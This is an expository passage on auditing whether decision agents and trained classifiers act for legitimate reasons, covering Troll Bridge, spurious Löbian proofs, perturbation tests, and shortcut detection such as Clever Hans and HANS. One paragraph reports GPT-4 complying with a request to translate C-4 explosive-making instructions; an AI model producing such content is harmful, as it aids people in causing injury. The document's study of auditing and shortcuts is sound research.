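1. Suppose A() = 1. By A's code, PA proves "A() = 1 implies U() = 10".
2. PA can verify that this proof exists and that the agent acts on it, so PA also proves A() = 1.
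3. PA therefore proves U() = 10. By U's code, this requires PA to be consistent, so PA proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a theory like PA that proves its own consistency is inconsistent.
5. PA is therefore inconsistent, and U returns 0.

PA has no proof that action 1 implies any outcome other than 0. If it did, the agent would find that action 1 implies 10 and take it, and by the argument above PA would be inconsistent. So the agent takes action 2 and receives 5. The conjecture makes 0 the legitimate estimate for action 1, because PA proves that action 1 implies 0 but not that it implies 10. But PA is consistent, so one would expect action 1 to yield 10. Eisenstat adds that even someone unsure about this should be surprised by a method that is certain of 0.

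The example also works with agents that have no oracle. If A searches only for proofs up to length n, the proof that action 1 implies 0 remains short, growing only with the logarithm of n. PA can now also prove that action 1 implies 10, but this proof must be longer than n, or the agent would find it and take action 1. A transcript of the agent's run provides such a proof, because it shows that the agent does not take action 1. The short proof is not empty, but it gives the wrong payoff. An auditor who preferred either short or non-empty proofs would still choose it over the long proof, which is empty but gives the right payoff.

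### Measuring the distance to a contradiction

*proof length and logical counterfactuals revisited* tries to repair the conjecture with an idea from a conversation with Jonathan Lee and Holger Dell. It adds what we believe about the world, including the consistency of PA, to the assumption that the agent takes the action, rather than comparing proofs in PA alone. These axioms may contradict each other and so prove everything, but some conclusions still have much shorter proofs than others.

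Let d(φ) be the length of the shortest proof of a sentence φ from the chosen axioms. The revised measure scores φ as

ν(φ) = d(¬φ) / (d(¬φ) + d(φ)).

If φ has a proof of length 100 and its negation has one of length 9,900, φ scores 0.99. The shorter the shortest proof of a contradiction, the less extreme any score can be. If that proof has length 8, all scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9. This seems reasonable, because it is hard to be confident about anything when the assumptions plainly contradict each other.

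In Eisenstat's world, the axioms are PA, "PA is consistent" and A() = 1. U() = 10 follows from these almost immediately by reading U's code. The proof of U() = 0 is longer because it must use Gödel's theorem. The measure therefore gives 10 a high score, as intended. The revised conjecture is that high scores pick out the right counterfactuals if the added theory is strong enough.

Eisenstat also found a counterexample to a version of this that adds the soundness of PA (everything PA proves is true) instead of its consistency. Suppose an arithmetical statement X has no proof or disproof shorter than some length L. Action a pays 10 if X is true and 0 if X is false, and any other action pays 5. The agent takes action a only if it finds a proof shorter than L that action a implies 10. It finds none and receives 5.

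Now assume A() = a. By the agent's code, its search must have succeeded, so PA proves that A() = a implies U() = 10. Since PA is sound, the implication is true, so U() = 10. This argument is very short and works whether X is true or false. If X is false, action a would yield 0, but the measure still favors 10. The error now makes the rejected action look too good, so reasoning backwards does not always produce a pessimistic estimate.

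*Counterfactual Induction* is a later attempt to turn proof length into a working method. It adapts logical induction so that sentences have values even under impossible assumptions. The simplest rule would give a sentence a low value if adding it to the assumptions makes a contradiction much easier to reach. Under that rule, a sentence unrelated to the assumptions would have a value of 1, and so would its negation, because neither makes the contradiction easier to reach. The post therefore adds requirements, including that the values of a sentence and its negation add up to 1.

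The resulting values are not probabilities. Suppose exactly one of four events must happen, and the statement "one of these three happens" has a value of about ½ for every choice of three. There are four such statements, so their values add up to about 2. Their probabilities would have to add up to 3, because each event appears in three of the four statements. The post uses a generalized kind of probability instead, but it does not show that all its requirements can hold together.

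A well-defined value for an impossible assumption isn't necessarily a legitimate one. Eisenstat originally devised the bridge problem to counter proof-length methods, and *Troll Bridge* explains that these methods extend the idea behind the chicken rule and so have the same problems.

### Reasoning from effect to cause

Eisenstat locates the fault in the inference from A() = 1 to the conclusion that the agent's proof search succeeded. The search causes the action, so this inference goes from effect to cause. It is logically valid, but it does not describe what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

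Statisticians draw this distinction with Bayesian networks, causal diagrams whose arrows run from causes to effects. Seeing a wet pavement is evidence that it has rained, but hosing the pavement does not make it rain. To work out the effect of hosing, they cut the arrows leading into "the pavement is wet" and let the change spread only along the arrows leading out. Eisenstat writes that logic has no good analogue of this operation. A proof has no arrows, and a prover can combine facts about the agent's code and the world's code in any order.

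Every example in this section contains the same step. The table compares the outcome that each backward argument gives for the rejected action with the outcome a program would get if it always took that action.

| World | What the argument infers from the action | Derived outcome | Outcome for a program that always takes the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troll Bridge | PA is inconsistent | −10 | 10 |
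| Fallenstein's problem | PA proves that the agent won't take it | 0 | 10 |
| Eisenstat's first counterexample | the search succeeded, so PA is inconsistent | 0 | 10 |
| Eisenstat's counterexample to the revised measure | the search succeeded, so X is true | 10 | 10 if X is true, 0 if X is false |

A program that always takes the same action is an imperfect standard because it is a different agent. Fallenstein gives the example of a world that punishes an agent for doing the same as some fixed program A′. If A′ plays, it loses whichever action it takes. A different program could win, but we can't infer from this what A′ should have done.

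Demski compares Troll Bridge to the smoking lesion, a well-known puzzle in decision theory. In the puzzle, a lesion makes people inclined to smoke and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by what one would expect after learning that one had taken it. It seems to advise against smoking, because smokers are likely to have the lesion. Agents that search for proofs evaluate actions in a similar way, by adding the action to what they know and seeing what follows. In Troll Bridge, a fault in the agent's logic takes the place of the lesion.

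An auditor could mark every step that infers something about the agent's search from the agent's action, and treat any estimate that relies on such a step as suspect. This would catch all four cases in the table, but also some useful inferences. A commenter on *proof length and logical counterfactuals revisited* first defended the backward step in Eisenstat's counterexample, then accepted that it looked like a mistake. The commenter still thought that an agent needs to reason backwards a short way to recognize that a differently written program will make a related choice. In Newcomb's problem, for example, the predictor may be such a program.

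*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* relies on this kind of inference. Game theorists usually assume that when one player considers a different action, the other players' policies stay the same. The framework drops this assumption, so an agent can treat its own action as evidence about the world it is in. Mutual cooperation then becomes a possible equilibrium in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where standard game theory predicts that both players defect.

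Another proposal is to put logical statements in causal order, with the agent's action before its consequences. Eisenstat is pessimistic about this and finds it absurd that there should be a fact about whether 417 × 596 = 248,532 comes before or after 251 × 622 = 156,122.

### Whether the reasoning is really a mistake

Several commenters on *Troll Bridge* saw nothing wrong with the agent's reasoning. As one summarized it, the agent will cross only if it has proved that crossing is a good idea. Proving that would amount to proving its own consistency, which only an inconsistent theory can do, so it should not cross.

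Demski answers with a chess example. A player sees that moving the queen into danger forces checkmate in four moves, but then reasons that only poor players put their queen in danger, that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, and that the move is therefore bad. This is a mistake because the player should work out what the move leads to before deciding whether it is a sign of incompetence.

The commenter replied that such reasoning can be sensible. Someone whose skill varies from day to day and who has just made several foolish moves should be wary of plans that require skill. Demski conceded this and narrowed the complaint to circular cases, in which the move looks foolish only because the player expects to play badly after it, and the player expects to play badly only because the move looks foolish. Demski also conceded that the purely logical agent might be reasoning sensibly, since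 it has an independent reason never to take the risk. The probabilistic agent has no such reason, because it could cross as a calculated risk.

Eisenstat considered another defense, that the estimate is right given what PA can prove, but was not satisfied with it. We are confident that PA is consistent, but PA cannot prove it, so perhaps an agent that reasons in PA may treat PA's consistency as an open question, and even as depending on the agent's own action. But if PA lacks the information needed to determine what crossing leads to, one would expect it to leave the outcome undecided. Instead, it proves a definite but wrong answer.

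For an auditor, the most useful reply is that the agent's reasoning would be correct for an outside observer. An observer who knows the agent's code and sees it start to cross should conclude that PA is inconsistent and expect an explosion. The agent's mistake is using this prediction to decide whether to cross. An auditor who finds every inference in the proof convincing may therefore be judging it as a prediction about the agent, when the agent needed to compare its options.

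### Agents that do cross

The Löb argument needs the step from "PA proves S" to "the agent would not cross for a good reason", so it would fail if the agent did not act on every proof it found. *passing troll bridge* builds such an agent by modifying logical induction. In its version of the problem, the payoff is 1 for crossing, 0.5 for staying, and 0 if the troll blows up the bridge, which it does only when the agent crosses in order to explore.

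In the standard market, once a sentence has been proved, traders can bet unlimited amounts on it without risk. A single trader can then outweigh everyone else, so a proof that crossing fails could make the agent stay. The modified market limits how much each trader can bet. It also includes an "enforcer", a trader with a large starting budget that buys shares in successful crossing whenever their price drops below 51 cents. The enforcer spends its whole budget by the time the price falls to 50.5 cents. As long as its money lasts, the agent values crossing at more than 0.5, so it crosses.

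Traders who bet against the enforcer lose money on average, because the bridge usually holds. The argument that they almost never exhaust the enforcer's budget depends on an unproved result about gambling and on the assumption that news of explosions does not arrive faster than news of successful crossings. The post calls its own solution "horribly hacky". An auditor would find the agent's reason for crossing only partly legitimate. The decision does respond to the world, because the enforcer would go broke if crossing kept failing, but the designer chose the enforcer's budget and bets to make the agent cross.

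In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski finds this kind of looseness about logic unprincipled. Making the agent respect proofs more strictly would improve its beliefs in other respects, yet it would make this decision worse. Demski prefers to keep two estimates apart, the outcome the agent would expect on learning that it had crossed and the outcome it uses to decide whether to cross. Suppose the decision estimate for crossing is 10, and a proof that crossing leads to −10 would not change it. Then:

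1. Suppose there is a proof that crossing implies −10.
2. The agent still values crossing at 10, so it crosses for its usual reason.
3. The troll has no dumb reason to punish, so the agent receives 10.
4. The existence of the proof therefore does not make its conclusion true, and Löb's theorem does not apply.

With the argument blocked, nothing forces the agent to expect −10 if it learns that it crossed, so both estimates can be 10. This agreement matters to Demski, who argues that an agent whose two estimates differ can be led into a series of bets that it is sure to lose. The estimates need to differ only in the imagined case where the proof exists. Demski had not yet worked out a decision theory that ensures this in general.

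A commenter on *Troll Bridge* objected that such an agent would have to ignore conclusive evidence that its estimate was wrong. Demski agreed that it would in the imagined case, but replied that the agent would never see such a proof.

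## Changing the decision problem and running the agent again

In a perturbation test, the auditor changes one feature of the decision problem, runs the agent again, and checks whether the decision changes as a legitimate reason would require. The auditor does not have to judge which steps of a proof count against the agent, and can also test an agent with a halting oracle, which may leave no proof to read.

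If an agent compares actions by how the world responds to them, its decision should depend on the payoffs and nothing else. This gives a prediction for each change the auditor might make:

| Change | What a legitimate reason predicts |
|---|---|
| A payoff, so that another action becomes best | The agent switches to that action |
| A payoff, so that the same action stays best | No switch |
| The order in which the agent tries outcomes | No switch |
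| The limit on proof length, if the natural proofs still fit | No switch |
| The code of U, but not what it returns | No switch |

The timing of the change also matters, because only a change the agent knows about when it settles on a policy can show what its decision depends on. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes such changes from those that come afterwards, when the agent can no longer adapt. A proof-searching agent reads the code of U every time it runs, so the auditor only needs to edit U before the run.

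### The three agents with different payoffs

In the original world, action 1 has a payoff of 5, action 2 has a payoff of 10, and ties go to action 2. Agents 0-0 and 20-20 take action 2, and Agent 1-0 takes action 1. Benson-Tilsen's safety rule also gives their choices for other payoffs.

If the auditor raises the payoff of action 1 from 5 to 15, action 1 becomes the best choice, so an agent will take action 2 only if action 2 dominates action 1. Action 2 dominates only if its payoff and the first outcome the agent tries for it are both better than the first outcome the agent tries for action 1.

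- For Agent 0-0, the payoff of 10 beats 0. The first outcome for action 2 is also 0, which beats the 0 for action 1 because ties go to action 2. Action 2 dominates, so the agent stays with it and gets 10.
- For Agent 20-20, the payoff of 10 does not beat 20. Action 2 does not dominate, so the agent switches to action 1 and gets 15.

The test separates two agents that acted identically in the original world, but only if the auditor changes which action is best. If the auditor instead raises the value of action 2 from 10 to 12, action 2 is still best, so the agent with a good reason and the agent with an empty one both pass by staying with it.

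The table gives the action each agent takes, with its payoff in brackets.

| Payoffs of actions 1 and 2 | Best action | Agent 0-0 | Agent 1-0 | Agent 20-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 10 (original) | 2 | 2 (10) | 1 (5) | 2 (10) |
| 15 and 10 | 1 | 2 (10) | 1 (15) | 1 (15) |
| 5 and 12 | 2 | 2 (12) | 1 (5) | 2 (12) |
| 5 and −5 | 1 | 1 (5) | 1 (5) | 1 (5) |
| 30 and 25 | 1 | 2 (25) | 1 (30) | 2 (25) |

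Changing which action is best does not always reveal whether the agent's reason was legitimate. When action 2 pays −5, Agent 0-0 switches correctly, because the Löb argument that rules out action 1 works only while action 2 pays at least 0. The agent's original choice therefore depended on the payoff of action 2, but not on the payoff of action 1.

It is therefore best to raise only the payoff of the rejected action. Neither condition for action 2 to dominate action 1 involves the payoff of action 1. If both conditions hold, the agent keeps taking action 2 however high the auditor raises that payoff. Otherwise, it switches as soon as action 1 has the higher payoff. This change also helps with the agent that tries 5 first for both actions, for which the four checks on the stored pairs could not show which proof mattered. That agent still takes action 2 when the payoff of action 1 is 15.

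The last row is a false alarm, because the test correctly finds a bad reason in the new world, but the agent did not have that reason in the original one. Agent 20-20 compares the true payoffs in the original world, but its lists start too low for a world that pays 30 and 25. PA can then prove that the agent does not take action 1, and the agent stores an empty 20 for that action.

Agent 1-0 shows why one favorable result is not enough either. It takes action 1 whatever the payoff of action 2, so raising action 1's payoff to 15 makes its choice correct. Its reason is no better, because it still compares 15 with a supposed payoff of 0 for action 2. An auditor who first tested the agent on this version of the problem could expose the bad reason by raising action 2's payoff to 20.

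### Changing the search and rewriting the world

The auditor can also keep the value of both bills the same and change the order in which the agent tries outcomes. If Agent 0-0 tries 1 first for action 1 instead of 0, it becomes Agent 1-0 and takes the $5. If Agent 20-20 tries 21 first for action 1, it still takes the $10. Reordering outcomes further down the lists affects none of these agents, so that version of the test is uninformative. A large enough change can also make a good agent choose wrongly. For example, lowering Agent 20-20's first outcomes to 1 and 0 turns it into Agent 1-0 as well.

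For an agent with limited time, the auditor can vary the limit on proof length. Raising the limit gives the agent more time to think, which should not make a good decision worse. This test exposes the agent that Demski and Garrabrant describe, which takes the $10 only by default and switches to the $5 once the limit is high enough for it to find the spurious proof.

The results are harder to interpret when U is rewritten without changing what it returns. The rewrite makes no difference to agents with a halting oracle if PA can prove that the two versions are equivalent, because PA then proves the same payoffs as before. It can make a large difference to an agent that checks the shortest proofs first because, as Demski and Garrabrant note, the shortest proof about a less predictable world may be spurious. Such an agent might take the $10 for a legitimate reason in the simple world and the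 $5 in the rewritten one. It would fail the test even though its original reason was legitimate, so the failure would show only that the reason was fragile.

The opposite mistake is possible when the auditor changes a payoff and the difficulty of the problem together. In cousin_it's world where a long computation gives action 2 a payoff of 0, the agent may take action 1, which pays 5, because of a short spurious proof. There are two ways to make action 2 pay 10:

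- The auditor alters only the last step of the computation. The natural proof is still long and the spurious one is still short, so the agent may take action 1 again and fail the test.
- The auditor replaces the whole computation with the line "return 10". The natural proof is now short. An agent that reads short proofs first may find it and switch to action 2.

The agent passes in the second version, even though its original decision rested on the spurious proof. An auditor who changes a payoff should therefore keep the difficulty of reasoning about the world roughly the same.

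### Defining reasons by intervention

Some researchers use changes of this kind to define acting for a reason. Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

In their example, the agent is a mouse on icy ground that can go left or right to look for cheese. It moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right finds it 70% of the time and going left finds it 30% of the time. If the experimenter lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1 and the mouse learns of the change, it should go left.

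Agent 0-0 is an agent by this definition because it adapts when action 2 yields −5. The definition classifies whole systems, so we cannot use it to determine whether a particular decision had a good reason.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, come closer by defining which outcomes an agent acts for. An agent intends to cause an outcome if another action would be just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to cause that outcome too. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob would no longer want to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, so he intends to get the money. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would still want to start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

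An agent may also act for several reasons together, so the full definition uses the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would make the other action just as good.

Ward and colleagues give two versions of the definition. The subjective version evaluates the other action in the agent's own model of the world. The behavioral version asks whether the agent in fact changes its policy when someone fixes the outcome, so an observer can apply it without knowing what the agent believes or wants. They prove that the versions agree under two conditions:

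- The agent chooses optimally after every such change.
- The agent prefers its policy to the alternative only when that policy is strictly better.

The running example violates both conditions. Suppose the auditor guarantees that action 1 also pays $10. Under the subjective version, Agents 0-0 and 20-20 both intended to get $10, since each had stored 10 for action 2 and less for action 1. Under the behavioral version, neither did, because both still take action 2, which wins ties. If the auditor guarantees $15 instead, only Agent 20-20 switches to action 1. The two agents had the same goal, but only Agent 20-20 had worked out what action 1 would pay. The subjective definition does not measure that difference because it takes the agent's beliefs as given.

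### What success across many changes implies

An agent may pass one perturbation test by luck. Several theorems show what follows if an agent does well across a very large set of changes.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes a single decision in an environment that someone can alter in many ways. They prove that if the agent chooses optimally after every alteration, its choices are enough to reconstruct the causes and probabilities in the environment that affect its payoff. If its choices are only nearly optimal, the reconstruction is approximate.

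The proof mixes different alterations in varying proportions and looks for the mixture at which the agent's best action changes. Each switching point gives information about the probabilities. Similarly, an auditor can gradually raise the payoff of action 1. If Agent 20-20 switches just above 10, the auditor learns what the agent expects from action 2.

The theorem depends on strong assumptions:

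- The agent's decision affects its payoff but not the environment.
- The best decision depends on the environment.
- The agent does well after every mixture of "local" alterations, which change the value of one variable without reference to the others. They must cover every variable in the environment.
- The payoff function stays the same, and the person reconstructing the model knows it.
- The environment is not one of a few finely tuned exceptions.

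In the proof, the agent also knows which alteration has taken place. This makes its task easier, so it would need at least the same knowledge if it weren't told. Richens and Everitt expected the theorem to extend to decisions that affect the environment. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) cites a later paper on that case by Matteo Ceriscioli and Karthika Mohan.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, vary the agent's goals instead of its environment. Their agent can pursue goals with up to n steps, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Let P be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. They prove that an observer can estimate P from the agent's choices with an error of at most

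√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P is 0.5 and the agent is perfect at goals of up to 51 steps, the error is at most 0.1. If the agent achieves only half the best possible success rate, the error is at most about 0.14.

The observer learns P by offering the agent a bet on how often the action will lead to that next state over many attempts. The agent's first move commits it to either "at most k times" or "more than k times". If the true probability is 70%, a competent agent betting on 100 attempts switches its bet when k is close to 70.

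This theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that every state is reachable from every other, and that the probabilities do not change over time. It also assumes that the agent can see which state it is in and does not choose at random. In simulations with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues still recovered the probabilities with a low average error from agents that failed completely at some goals.

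Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose at random and cannot see the whole state, and reduces the number of goals the agent must be good at. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only that the agent does well on average over the test goals.

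Neither theorem applies directly to the choice between $5 and $10. The 2024 theorem excludes changes to the payoff function. The 2025 theorem requires goals with more than one step. Richens and colleagues prove that even an agent that achieves immediate outcomes perfectly need not have a model of the world.

The theorems also do not show how an agent reached a particular decision. Richens and colleagues stress that they prove only that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Nayebi adds that even exact outcome probabilities for every action do not generally determine what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently. For example, two actions might each succeed half the time. A single coin toss could decide the result for both, or each could have its own toss. The probabilities are the same either way, but only with a shared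 toss does the failure of one action mean that the other would have failed too.

### A new run is a new search

Editing U gives the agent a different theorem to prove, and the new proof may have little in common with the old one. A perturbation test therefore shows how the agent tends to choose across a range of worlds, but it does not identify the proof behind the decision under review. For example, Agent 0-0 relies on an empty estimate in the original world but compares the true payoffs when action 2 yields −5.

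When a decision has two sufficient reasons, removing only one at a time can also hide their role. Suppose cousin_it's long computation ends in 0, so that both the natural proof and the spurious one favor action 1. If the auditor alters the searcher so that the spurious proof no longer works, an agent with enough time finds the natural one. If the auditor instead makes the natural proof too long to find, the spurious one remains. The agent takes action 1 both times, which might suggest that neither proof mattered. The auditor has to remove both at once to see that at least one was needed, just as a true "a or b" with both parts true becomes false only if both parts are made false.

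The definition of intention allows for this by using sets of outcomes, but Ward and colleagues acknowledge that checking every relevant set is infeasible. Fixing one outcome shows only whether that outcome alone was a sufficient reason.

### Worlds that respond to the test

Benson-Tilsen's safety rule assumes that the payoff depends only on the action. If part of the world reads the agent's code, changing the agent can also change the world. Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, describes a game in which an agent may choose one of two boxes. A predictor with access to the agent's source code puts −$1 in the box it expects the agent to choose and $3 in the other.

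An agent that chooses box A loses $1 while box B holds $3. If an auditor concludes that B was the better choice and rewrites the agent to choose it, the predictor reads the new code and puts the −$1 in B. Whichever box the agent is built to choose is the worse one, so the auditor can't judge the choice against a fixed best box.

The auditor can still test the agent's decision about whether to play. Anyone who plays loses $1, so a sensible agent declines. If the auditor changes the payoff from −$1 to $1, a sensible agent accepts. Causal decision theory, which evaluates an action only by what it causes, treats the contents of the boxes as already fixed. Casper explains that an agent following this theory plays the original game repeatedly and loses every time. It would accept the new game too, so the auditor would learn that its decision does not respond to the loss.

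Forcing an agent to try the other action can mislead for a similar reason. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying to be a security guard, whose interviewer can read its source code. If the agent steals once at random, the interviewer may not foresee it, or may not think a one-off anomaly worth punishing. If the agent normally steals, the interviewer will see that in the code. A forced theft therefore shows the payoff of an unpredictable theft rather than the payoff of a policy of stealing.

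In Troll Bridge, the outcome depends on the agent's reasons, but the agent passes a simple perturbation test because it crosses when the auditor deletes the troll. The test correctly shows that the troll affected the agent's decision, but it does not show that the agent reasoned backwards about the troll.

A change can also affect what the agent is trying to do. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making C-4, an explosive. It complied, but refused when they added that the user already knew how to make C-4. Read literally, the behavioral definition implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make the explosive. Ward and colleagues suggest two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognized what the instructions were for until the added sentence named the explosive, or the sentence may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm.

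### Agents that pass every test so far

Any finite set of tests leaves some behavior undetermined. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) describe a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and has learned their effects exactly. They construct two models of how the treatments work. Both match everything an observer has seen, including how often each treatment succeeds and how often patients have good blood pressure.

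The models differ for patients who take a second drug that guarantees good blood pressure. In one model, the first treatment succeeds for 20% of these patients and the second treatment for 80%. In the other, the first succeeds for 80% and the second for 40%. The AI's past behavior fits both models, so the observer cannot tell which treatment it will choose. Testing it on such patients would show which one it chooses but leave similar questions about other changes unanswered.

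The same thing happens with a proof-searching agent that tries 12 first for action 1 and 7 first for action 2. By the safety rule, this agent takes the best action in every row of the payoff table above, which none of the three agents in the table does. If the payoff for action 1 is raised from its original 5 to 8, action 2 still pays 10 and is still best, but action 1 now dominates it, because 8 and 12 are both greater than 7. The agent switches to action 1 and gets 8.

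In this case, a change to the payoffs that leaves the best action the same exposes the fault, because the agent switches to a different action when it shouldn't. An auditor who knows the first outcome on each list can use the safety rule to find such payoffs, but one who sees only the agent's decisions has to find them by trial and error.

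## Shortcut tests for trained classifiers

A trained classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs or sentences, into categories. A training algorithm, rather than a person, produces its decision rule by adjusting the program's numerical weights until it correctly labels most of a large set of examples. An auditor has to change the inputs and watch the answers, or estimate which features of an input mattered, because there is no proof to read and no list of first outcomes from which to calculate where the classifier will go wrong.

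A classifier can be right for a wrong reason if some other feature accompanies the label in the training data. If nearly every photograph of a boat shows water, a classifier can find boats by looking for water, but this fails when a boat is in dry dock. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut, and they call relying on it "Clever Hans" behavior, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was reading his questioners' faces and could not answer when he couldn't see them.

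The usual test of a classifier is its accuracy on examples held back from training. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026), a study of fake-news and sarcasm detectors that relied on text length, explains why this test misses shortcuts. A random split leaves the shortcut equally common in the training and held-out examples, so a classifier that relies on it does well on both.

### The horse classifier and the source tag

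Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older method based on statistics about small patches of an image. They tested both on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. The two did almost equally well at recognizing horses, with average precision of 81.60 out of 100 for the network and 80.45 for the Fisher vector classifier.

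Lapuschkin and colleagues then made heatmaps that estimate how much each pixel contributed to the answer. The network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, but the other classifier's heatmaps highlighted the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs carried a tag naming their source. Researchers had used the collection for almost a decade without noticing the tags.

Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag by editing the photographs. When they cut the tag out of a horse photograph, the classifier no longer recognized the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a sports car, the Fisher vector classifier's output changed from "car" to "horse".

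The two classifiers resemble Agents 20-20 and 0-0, whose results were the same although only Agent 20-20 had a legitimate reason. But the network also used a shortcut. Its input had to be square, so the researchers padded the edges of each photograph, and the network recognized aeroplanes by this padding, which was mostly plain blue in aeroplane photographs. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed this when they inspected the heatmaps by eye, and found it only after a program had sorted the heatmaps into groups.

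### Word overlap and entailment

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) looked for a shortcut in classifiers that performed natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "The actor paid the judge" follows from "The judge was paid by the actor." A classifier could get this right by checking that every word in the first sentence appears in the second. But the same rule would wrongly conclude that "The actor paid the judge" follows from "The actor was paid by the judge."

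The rule works well in training. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 examples that support it and 261 that contradict it in MNLI, the large dataset on which they trained their models.

The HANS test set has 30,000 sentence pairs made from templates. It covers three versions of the shortcut, in which the second sentence reuses words from the first, repeats an unbroken stretch of it, or repeats a complete grammatical unit. For each version, the shortcut gives the right answer for 5,000 pairs and the wrong answer for the other 5,000. A classifier that relies on the shortcut should do very well on one half and very badly on the other.

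All four models that McCoy and colleagues tested were almost always right where the shortcut worked. Where it failed, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases, although guessing would have given 50%. One of them was BERT, then among the best language models, which had scored 84% on MNLI's own test set.

Crowd workers got 76% of the sentence pairs right, so the pairs were not simply too hard. The shortcut does not explain the workers' mistakes, because they did about as well when the second sentence followed from the first (75%) as when it didn't (77%).

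McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 similar examples to the training data, and most of the models did very well on HANS. To check whether the models had just memorized the templates, they left some kinds of sentence out of the added data. BERT handled some of the missing kinds well. But when they left out passive sentences with a valid conclusion, BERT got none of those right, probably because it had learned a new shortcut from the remaining passive examples, that the conclusion never follows from a passive sentence.

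### Contrast sets

McCoy and colleagues built a test for a particular shortcut they suspected. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed a more general method in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. An expert takes an example from an ordinary test set and makes a small edit that changes the correct answer but leaves everything else in place, including any shortcuts. In a film review, for example, the expert might keep the remarks about the director's ambition and change the verdict from failure to success. If a classifier relies on something in the unedited part, it will give the same answer as before.

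The original example and its edited versions form a contrast set. Gardner and colleagues measured a model's accuracy on the edited examples and its consistency, the share of sets in which it gets every example right. The table shows three of the ten datasets they used.

| Task | Accuracy on original test | Accuracy on edited examples | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? (IMDb) | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
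| Yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% |
| Is a sentence true of two photographs? (NLVR2) | 76.4% | 61.1% | 30.1% |

Human readers did about as well on the edited film reviews (93.9%) as on the originals (94.3%).

A contrast set works like a payoff change that makes a different action best. In both tests, passing is weaker evidence than failing. Gardner and colleagues write that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power", because nobody can test every input close to the original.

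The auditor of a formal agent knows what to change, because the payoffs are all in the code of U. A photograph has no comparable list of what might influence a classifier, so someone must think of the source tag before a test can remove it. Gardner and colleagues' method relies less on guessing, because a small edit can preserve a shortcut that nobody has noticed. But the edit may also remove the shortcut by accident. If an expert replaces a tagged horse photograph with a photograph of a cow from the web, the tag disappears along with the horse. A classifier that relied on the tag then stops answering "horse" and passes the test.

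### Penalizing a feature during training

If people already know which features are irrelevant, they can discourage a classifier from using them. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, did this with input gradients, which measure how much a classifier's output would change if one input feature changed slightly. Annotators mark features that should not matter, and training adds a penalty to the usual measure of error:

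λ Σₙ Σ_d ( A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ log ŷₙₖ )²

Here x_nd is feature d of example n, and ŷₙₖ is the probability the classifier gives to label k for that example. A_nd is 1 if the annotators marked the feature as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, so only marked features add to the penalty. λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the loss for wrong answers.

Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on images of handwritten digits with a small gray square in one corner. In the training images, the shade of the square depended on the digit. In the test images, it was random. An ordinary network reached 99.6% accuracy in training but only 55% on the test. The same kind of network reached 96% on the test when the digits had no squares. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to that level.

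The recovery on the test is better evidence that the answer no longer depends on the square than a low penalty is. The test uses random shades, so it checks this dependence directly, whereas the penalty limits only the effect of small changes near the training examples.

Ross and colleagues also considered the case where nobody knows the shortcut. They trained a series of classifiers, penalizing each for relying on the features that earlier ones had used most. With the digits, the second classifier had already stopped relying on the squares, though some later ones began to use them again. An expert still has to review the series and decide which classifier's decisions rest on the best reasons.

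### What an attribution map measures

Heatmaps like the ones that exposed the horse classifier are attribution maps, which give each input feature a score for its part in the output. One widely used method is integrated gradients. It compares the input x with a baseline x̄, such as a black image, and gives feature i the score

(xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂xᵢ dα

S is the classifier's output for the label in question. As α goes from 0 to 1, the input changes from the baseline to x. The formula averages the output's sensitivity to feature i along the way and multiplies that average by the total change in the feature. The scores for all features add up to the total change in the output.

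An invented example shows what such a map doesn't establish. Let x₁ be 1 if a photograph shows a horse shape and x₂ be 1 if it has the tag, with a baseline of 0 for both. Three classifiers combine these features differently, but all output 1 for a tagged photograph of a horse.

| How the classifier combines the features | Score for horse shape | Score for tag | Output if someone removes the tag |
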